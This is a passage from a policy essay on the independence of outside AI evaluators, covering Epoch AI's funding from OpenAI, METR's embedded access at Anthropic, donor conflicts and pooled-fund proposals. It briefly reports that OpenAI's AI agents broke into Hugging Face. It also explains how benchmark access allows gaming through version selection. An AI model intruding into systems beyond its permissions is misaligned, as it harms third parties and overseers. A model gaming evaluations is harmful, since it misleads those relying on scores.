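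OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owned them. It could see the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. At the time, Epoch was finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had not known that OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

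Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing who funded the benchmark, or that OpenAI could see much of it, until around the launch of o3. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

The fee paid for a high-quality, expensive benchmark that Epoch wanted to build anyway. The secrecy caused most of the harm. If Epoch had taken the same money under a contract that let it name OpenAI, contributors could have considered the funding when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have considered it when judging the 25% score.

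OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems would have mattered even under an open contract. A developer that has access to a test can benefit without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model on the test and choosing the one that scores best. Other developers could not do this with FrontierMath.

Hidden solutions make it possible to check for an unfair advantage by comparing a model's score on the hidden set with its score on the rest. But with only 50 hidden problems and 250 visible ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points for a model that solves about a quarter of each set. The comparison would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but it would probably miss a five-point advantage.

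In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and found that it solved only about 10% of the problems. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's was dishonest, because the two tests used different selections of problems, and OpenAI might have used more computing power or a more elaborate set-up. But Epoch published a result that made its client's announcement look much less impressive, and OpenAI still hired it again in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and work on a verifier for a new set of open problems.

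Epoch now lists its contracts publicly. Since FrontierMath it has worked for three other developers as well as OpenAI:

| Developer | Work for which Epoch AI lists a contract |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25), FrontierMath data audit (2026), verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25), model evaluations (2025), evaluating an AI "co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
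| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch AI lists who pays it and gives amounts for most of its large donations, but it gives none for its contracts and may leave out those worth less than $30,000. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how much Epoch depends on fees. That dependence is probably low, since Coefficient Giving alone gave Epoch about $26 million in 2026.

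Epoch has also committed to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, both of which its first contract with OpenAI kept secret. When it chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. These are good rules, but Epoch will have to insist on them in each negotiation, and a large developer can offer the money to someone else.

### Evaluators inside the company

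In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about exposing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

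The Reuters story covers both developers' talks with evaluators in general, but Kalkar and colleagues cite it right after describing Anthropic's deal with Accenture, which makes it look like a report of a dispute over that deal. The story is good evidence that Anthropic wanted control over publication, but not that it argued with Accenture about this.

According to Reuters, the two sides also discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams. Staff might then be less willing to speak frankly to an evaluator. Another proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for its inside access. METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the strictest version of this rule does not seem to have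 been adopted.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its own pilots in November.

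| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes none | Anthropic pays | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require certain redactions but has no veto | More limited publication rights than METR's | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
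| End of the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw METR's access | Anthropic, as the client, can stop hiring Accenture | Pilots expire, Transluce's after six weeks and Apollo's after four months |

METR, which takes no payment, has the best terms at Anthropic, while the paid evaluator has weaker rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its better terms may owe more to its longer record of keeping secrets than to its refusal of money. But an evaluator that doesn't need a fee can more easily turn down a bad contract.

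Accenture has more at stake than its evaluation fee. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic). That business grows when companies trust Claude. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work, which may separate it from the people who sell Claude, but both groups are part of Accenture. Even if a pooled fund paid for every evaluation, Accenture would still have a reason to avoid damaging Claude's reputation.

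Under Apollo Research's norms, evaluators should be "fairly compensated", following the model of older and larger industries (Apollo Research). An embedded evaluator with this policy could lose both its access and any fee, while METR could lose only its access.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

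The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which address part of the essay's criticism by giving METR the right to publish without a veto. The objection about revocable authority still applies because Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor after a critical report.

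Dropping METR would be embarrassing for Anthropic, which has publicly committed to embedded evaluation. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic). These commitments make it harder to expel every evaluator, but Anthropic could replace METR with another and still keep them. OpenAI could drop an assessor more quietly. Its pilots end on a fixed date, so it could let one lapse after a harsh report without having to explain why.

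A longer fixed term of access would help more than another promise of editorial freedom. If Anthropic guaranteed METR two years of access, METR could publish a harsh report in the third month and still keep its access for the remaining 21. It would still have to think about renewal near the end, but it could publish most of its work before then.

### Findings that developers would rather not have read

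If dependence on access had captured METR, its reports should avoid conclusions that embarrass the companies that let it in. Several do not.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

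METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had given it the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some internal monitoring results (METR). An evaluator without access would have had to accept the survey without checking it. Cutting all ties with developers would therefore have led METR to write a less critical review, even though it would have been more independent.

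Anthropic published a new risk report in August, and a second review followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had described its own evidence, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative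 than "less than two".

When an evaluator publicly calls a developer's reasoning weak or its wording misleading, that is better evidence against capture than an alarming test score, which may even suit the developer.

Anthropic had the right to redact private information from the November review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. In the pilot earlier that year, METR reported only the redactions it judged highly relevant. Readers who know that something important is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

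Brinsa still complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the risk, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Redaction therefore does more harm in AI evaluation than in a field with established tests, where readers who cannot see the data at least know how the inspector reached a result.

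Five months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR much more access, so METR kept its place despite its harsh criticism. This suggests that q in the honesty condition is low for METR at Anthropic, at least for criticism of this kind. Epoch's experience with OpenAI after the disappointing o3 score suggests that q is low there too.

Both developers may have had good reasons to tolerate the criticism. Anthropic gains credibility from an evaluator that is visibly hard to please, especially one that agrees the catastrophic risks are low. A recommendation to postpone a profitable launch would be a much harder test of Anthropic's tolerance.

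The published reports are also a selected sample. Companies in METR's pilot could have left before METR published anything, and a developer that expects a bad result may never invite an evaluator. METR and Epoch have published some unwelcome findings, but outsiders cannot tell how many others were withheld because of contracts, redactions or an evaluator's own caution.

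## Paying evaluators without letting the developer choose

Evaluators that avoid developers' money depend on other funders, which have their own interests. A funder threatens an evaluator's independence most if it can also pick the evaluator, decide what to test, or punish findings it dislikes.

| Who supplies the money | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the scope | After an unwelcome finding |
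|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer and evaluator negotiate it | The developer can hire someone else |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, the developer chooses whom to admit | The evaluator, within its grants and its access | Donors can stop giving, and the developer can end access |
| A pooled fund | The fund | The fund | The evaluator keeps its fee, but contributors may put pressure on the fund |
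| An insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The insurer, according to the losses it covers | The insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover |
| A government | An agency, or the developer under the agency's rules | An agency or a law | The agency can act on the finding or keep it secret |

Of these payers, only a government can force a developer to give an evaluator access. The others need the developer's consent, so changing who pays removes only part of the developer's control.

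### Large gifts from few donors

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Two years earlier, its share of a joint grant with the research institute RAND was about $17 million (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs so much because it has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, and the salaries developers pay have soared.

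These gifts weaken the argument that evaluators must charge developers in order to grow. A second-level audit is estimated to cost $1 million or more, so $71 million would pay for dozens. But commitments can cover several years, and METR will have to raise the money again when they run out. Few other evaluators have METR's reputation with donors. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods and standards for auditing frontier AI, launched in January having raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for its first two years, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

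Donations can also create more dependence than fees do. Epoch AI has disclosed the amounts of about $50 million in large donations since 2022. About $47.8 million (96%) came from one funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Few readers would trust an evaluator that got that share of its donations from a developer, but Coefficient has no model that needs to pass a test. It attached no stated purpose to about 93% of the money, which leaves Epoch free to choose its topics, though Epoch still has to keep Coefficient interested if it wants another grant.

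Coefficient also funds other evaluators, including AVERI and Redwood Research. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. If Coefficient lost interest in evaluation, several organisations would need new money at the same time, and the funding-mapping study described earlier suggests that they would all apply to the same few foundations.

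Donors can also fail suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and its charitable fund collapsed with it. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers and creditors.

An evaluator can limit the damage by finding donors whose finances and opinions differ. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AVERI says no donor provides more than half of its funding (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*). That limit is much looser than the accountants' 15%, but Epoch would still exceed it.

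### Donors who own part of a developer

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many nonprofit evaluators are independent in name only, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that judged how clean those companies were. The essay traces connections between people and money but identifies no case of a donor changing a finding, so its argument is mainly about whether evaluators appear independent.

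*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. In its invented example, a father invests in an AI company, and his charity funds the evaluator that tests it. Bak-Coleman points out that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this.

The most important real case involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the *Times*, the couple moved their Anthropic stake, now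 worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

Public filings do not show who received the shares. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, the latest year in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, but the couple transferred the stake after that year ended. If Good Ventures received it, Anthropic's share price would affect how much money is available for Coefficient's grants, but if the recipient was an unrelated charity, the stake might not affect evaluators at all. The couple could clear this up by naming the recipient.

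Moskovitz answered that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger thinks Coefficient has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Coefficient's conflict-of-interest rules, staff who recommend grants must disclose close relationships and financial interests, and may have to step aside. But the public summary of these rules, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, covers the staff and does not mention what the main donors own.

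Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in assets, including $3 billion in one developer's shares, and gives an evaluator $20 million a year. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 5%, the foundation loses $150 million, more than seven times the evaluator's annual grant. But that is only 1.5% of the foundation's assets, and if it cut every grant by 1.5%, the evaluator would lose $300,000 a year. The fall in the share price puts little pressure on the evaluator unless the foundation resents the report and ends the grant.

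A donor who invested in a company because it seemed the most responsible may sincerely find evaluators more convincing when they agree with that judgment, and may prefer projects that examine the company's rivals. This subtler bias seems more likely than a desire to protect its shares, because I doubt that a donor who mainly wanted that would fund people to look for faults in the company.

Much more of this money is coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the listing, one estimate was that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. METR bans gifts from developers' employees, but some of this money may still reach it because it accepts money from pooled charitable funds.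 An employee could give to such a fund and let its managers choose the recipients, so the money could go to METR without the employee directing it there.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also warns that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the need for checks grew. The need would grow if a serious accident caused the fall, but less so if disappointing sales did. Foundations could reduce the risk by selling their AI shares early and promising evaluators several years of support in cash.

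Evaluators can have investments of their own. Epoch AI puts some of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it has more money to spend if AI becomes more important. This makes sense for a research group that studies AI trends, but Anthropic says an evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates. Epoch has tested models for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, and does not say which stocks it owns. An evaluator could avoid the question by not investing in any developer it might test.

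### A fund that developers pay into

A pooled fund would use developers' money but take away their choice of evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), published in Tech Policy Press, proposes the most concrete version for AI, called the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million a year at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualified as an assessor and which methods were acceptable, then select and pay the assessors and rotate them between developers.

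If five developers each spent $60 billion, the fund would collect $150 million a year. That would pay $500,000 each to 300 people, about as many as worked full-time on frontier evaluation in January. Money would no longer be the main constraint, but the fund would need to find enough qualified evaluators and get them access to the models.

Suppose an evaluator that receives $5 million from this fund publishes a harsh report, and the developer leaves in protest. The fund loses $30 million. If the fund cuts every grant by the same fraction, that evaluator loses $1 million and the other evaluators lose $29 million between them. The evaluator that published the report has less to fear than if the developer had been its only client, but the fund's managers and the other evaluators now have a reason to want milder reports.

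A voluntary fund therefore moves some of the pressure from the evaluator to the fund's managers. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These would help, but a voluntary fund can do little to sanction a member that is free to leave. A contract that committed each developer to five years of payments would give the managers more protection.

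Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if it trains some of the most capable models. A charge based on the computing power each developer uses, whether it owns or rents the machines, would be harder to avoid.

The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the first members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. This is probably the quickest way to start, but it would also give developers a large say in the founding rules, including the list of approved methods. They may therefore be able to choose an easy test even if they cannot choose the evaluator.

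A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving. Kalkar and colleagues ask how evaluators could be financially independent of the companies they evaluate without burdening taxpayers, and a levy would meet both conditions. Congress introduced such a levy in accounting after Enron, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a fee based on their market value, and a government agency approves its budget. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy pays only for checking the auditors' work.

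Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also say that developers, donors, investors and insurers should start funding checks on the quality of audits now. These checks cost less than paying for every audit, because only some reports need to be checked. If re-checking a report cost as much as writing it, a levy that paid to re-check one report in ten would need a tenth of the money. The checks would make a poor audit more likely to be exposed, but a developer could still drop an evaluator whose report it disliked.

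### Letting developers pay but not select

Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, has raised the idea of pooled funding, and also of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*). Under that rule, the developer would still pay for the evaluation, but someone else, such as a regulator or an accreditation body, would choose the evaluator.

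This approach treats the developer's choice of evaluator as the problem. If a developer cannot affect who gets its next contract, an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing it, even if the developer pays the evaluator directly. In the honesty condition, q falls to zero. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this, because the plants there lost control of both the payment and the choice of auditor.

Letting the developer reject even one evaluator without giving a reason could bring back all the pressure that the rule was meant to remove. This concession is likely because developers worry about who sees their secrets. Suppose four evaluators qualify and a lottery assigns one to each new model. Each has a one in four chance of the next $1 million contract, whatever it wrote last time. If the developer can reject one, that evaluator has no chance and the other three each have a one in three chance.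 If the developer always rejects the evaluator that annoyed it most, a harsh report lowers that evaluator's chance by 33 percentage points. The earlier worked example, in which the developer had a free choice, assumed a drop of 30 points.

Developers need a way to object to an evaluator that has leaked information or works for a rival. The body that assigns evaluators could require evidence for each objection and publish how many each developer makes. It would also have to set the price and minimum time for the work, because a developer that controlled these could underpay or rush an evaluator it had failed to reject.

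AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It could lose one of these six suppliers and keep working, though it could no longer test that company's models for free. Unlike METR, it also takes donations from current non-executive employees of frontier developers. These donors may well want their employers to face more scrutiny, as Brundage told Kahn, but many of them presumably also own shares in those companies.

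AVERI took no payment when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026. The test used a secure computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's model from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public saw no score. The aim was to try out the method, so the lack of a public score is not evidence that a finding was suppressed. But the test does show that the public can learn nothing about a model even when the evaluator takes no fee. According to MINT Research, Brundage is most confident that any explicit policy on payment is better than drifting towards developers' money and weak standards, as he thinks financial auditing did.

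### What drug companies got for their fees

The United States has used pooled industry money to review new drugs since 1992. Before then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began to pay the FDA, which used the money to hire more staff. In return, the FDA accepted a goal of completing 90% of ordinary reviews within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90% of priority reviews within six.

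A drug company cannot choose its FDA reviewer or get its fee back if the FDA rejects its drug. Approving a drug does not raise the FDA's fee revenue either, even though most of the fees now come from annual charges on drugs already approved. The law sets the total that the FDA should collect each year, and the FDA divides it among the companies, so one more approved drug mostly makes the other companies' shares a little smaller. An AI fund could copy this arrangement to avoid the certifiers' problem of earning more by approving more.

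The industry as a whole still has influence. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its commitments with the companies. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency could hardly do without them. The industry has also influenced how the fees are spent. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on watching for harm afterwards.

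In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting a boxed warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

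Safety withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, that interval would imply a withdrawal rate of about 3% to 36% for drugs approved just before a deadline. FDA staff replied a few months later that the data contained errors and that they found no significant link after correcting them. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that there was a link.

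Later research has not settled the matter. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, also in 2008, found no link between review speed and the number of serious side effects that followed. In 2012 Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. A 2017 study in *JAMA* by Nicholas Downing and colleagues covered 222 drugs and similar products approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of later safety problems, but those approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer.

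Downing's results suggest that speed alone does little harm. Reviewers may approve clearly good drugs quickly and argue over doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the last-minute approvals would have been riskier under any system. Or the deadline may cut those arguments short. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in 2021 that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December and before national holidays, and that these drugs cause more harm. Industry fees did not set those dates, so rushing to finish seems to be a problem regardless of who pays.

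The deadlines also had large benefits, because patients got useful drugs sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000. The fees therefore probably did more good than harm, even if some late approvals were mistakes.

This experience gives little reason to think that pooled fees make reviewers favour the companies that pay, but more reason to worry about the conditions that payers attach. AI evaluators, who cannot hold up a launch as the FDA can, would have even less time than they get now if a fund agreed to fast turnaround in exchange for money. The fund should instead guarantee a minimum testing time and, from the outset, pay for tests after launch.

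### Insurers and governments

An insurer has reason to want accurate evaluations because it loses money if it charges too little to cover a dangerous product. Insurance and inspection have been combined before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. Kahn reports that insurers could similarly require an audit before they cover an AI developer or a business that relies on its models.

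An insurer can lose only what its policy covers. If it has sold a developer $1 billion of cover, it pays $1 billion whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, and it pays nothing for harms the policy excludes. It would therefore pay for tests of common, moderately expensive failures before tests of the disasters that worry many evaluators most. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's risks are harder to insure than local accidents, and want stronger liability laws so that developers have more to lose. An insurer may also keep test results to itself, since knowing more about a risk than its competitors is valuable.

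Insurers have begun to fund the field. The AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in AI risks, has donated to AVERI, and two of its staff co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposals. The company would gain if audits became common, because it writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. It has no obvious reason to want lenient audits, unless it starts to compete for developers' business by making insurance easy to get.

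Governments can pay for evaluations that nobody else would buy, and can order a developer to cooperate. But they also have interests besides safety. A government may want its own country's developers to win, may buy their models for its armed forces, and may prefer to keep a dangerous capability secret. Its priorities can also change with an election. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on competitiveness and national security. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also had trouble keeping staff. An evaluator is safer with support from more than one government, as METR has from Britain and the EU, because no single government could then end its work by withdrawing.

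Kalkar and colleagues describe how American lawmakers have started to decide who should choose the evaluators. Under a pilot programme that Connecticut passed in May 2026, the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Licensing alone would not stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A law could instead make developers pay for the assessment and admit a qualified evaluator assigned by lottery, but no American state has passed one yet.

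## Rules that protect an evaluator's judgement

Changing who chooses and pays evaluators would take a law or an agreement among developers. An evaluator can adopt other safeguards on its own or insist on them in its next contract, but each deals with only some of the pressures on its judgement. For example, a ban on owning developers' shares doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract.

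### Telling readers about the money

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding. A reader who learns that a developer paid knows to be careful but has no way to tell how much to adjust the results.

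Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how people respond to such warnings in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). The 147 students in their experiment either guessed the value of coins in a jar or advised someone who was guessing. Advisers could examine the jars closely, while guessers saw them briefly from a distance. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of the guessers they advised learned about this.

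Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 a jar on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by less than $3 more than those who did not, which did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. They also earned less than the guessers who did not know.

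Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount their advice, or because they felt the warning left the guesser responsible. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up study by the same researchers, again found that disclosure increased exaggeration. It also found that people considered biased advice more acceptable once the recipient knew about the conflict of interest.

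These experiments paired strangers who had no reputation to lose. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let the people receiving advice pay to punish a biased adviser, and disclosure then helped. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014) let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose were more likely to turn it down, so that they could report having none. An evaluator makes the same choice whenever a developer offers a fee. Disclosure may therefore do more to discourage evaluators from accepting conflicts than to help readers correct for them.

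Who receives the disclosure also matters. American audit firms must describe every relationship that might affect their independence in writing to the client's audit committee, before they take on the client and every year afterwards. An AI evaluator that disclosed its fee only to the developer would give the developer no new information, because the developer paid the fee.

### Shares, friendships and future jobs

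An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer may still employ people who have them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly own shares. For example, the rule would bar a researcher who still owns $3 million of shares in a developer they used to work for from evaluating that developer. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 5%, the researcher would lose $150,000.

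A rule that bars evaluators from assessing a developer whose shares they own would still let them assess its main rival, although a harsh report on the rival might make their shares more valuable. A stricter rule would cover shares in any developer, or require new staff to sell them. Anthropic's staff and former staff can sell more easily now that its shares trade publicly.

Organisations need to check that staff follow such rules. At the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, auditors could not own shares in the firm's clients. In January 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an outside investigation that found 8,064 violations of the independence rules. Almost half of the firm's American partners had admitted at least one violation. Random checks then found that more than three-quarters of the partners tested had failed to report at least one. The case shows that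 asking staff to report their own conflicts misses many of them, although many of the violations were small and they don't show that any audit was biased.

Friendships are harder to regulate than donations. METR can refuse donations from developers' employees, but recusing every staff member with friends at a developer could leave few people to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that evaluators and developers' staff also belong to the same schools of thought about which risks matter. An evaluator could address that by including people from other fields in its reviews, but not by recusing staff.

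A future employer can influence a report as much as a current client can. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. American accounting law has a similar rule, under which an audit firm must give up a client if the client's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit within the past year.

Research on credit ratings shows why such moves might matter. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Before moving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

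More encouragingly, Elisabeth Kempf found in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that analysts who left Moody's for investment banks had rated complex securities more accurately than their colleagues. Banks looking for skilled staff may prefer analysts who have proved hard to fool. AI developers also hire for skill, so the prospect of such a job could encourage evaluators to work carefully, at least until they have a particular offer in mind.

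Cooling-off periods would be expensive for AI evaluators. If an evaluator pays a researcher $300,000 and a developer would pay $1 million, a one-year ban costs the researcher $700,000. Some good candidates would go straight to a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts of interest are especially important because so few people have the relevant expertise.

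Evaluators could adopt a less restrictive rule from American rating agencies. When an analyst leaves to work for a company they recently rated, the agency must review those ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced. An AI evaluator could likewise review a researcher's recent reports on a developer when the researcher leaves to work there. This would not stop a biased report from affecting a launch, but it would make the bias more likely to be discovered without delaying the researcher's move.

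Rotation is meant to limit the loyalty that people develop by working together for a long time. It is hard to combine with embedded evaluation, which benefits from staff who know a company's systems well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who work outside the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. They would lack some of the context, but they would not have to worry about straining relationships with people they see every day.

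### Keeping salespeople away from research

Separating sales from research keeps a customer's value out of discussions of a draft report. Investment banks are the best test of this safeguard. In 2003, ten of them agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had promoted the shares of companies whose business the banks wanted. The settlement and related rules barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay and from bringing analysts along to win clients.

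Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that, before the rules, analysts were more likely to recommend a company's shares if their bank did business with it. Afterwards they no longer were, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations on clients. Recommendations overall also became less informative, perhaps partly because many banks had replaced five-grade scales with three-grade ones.

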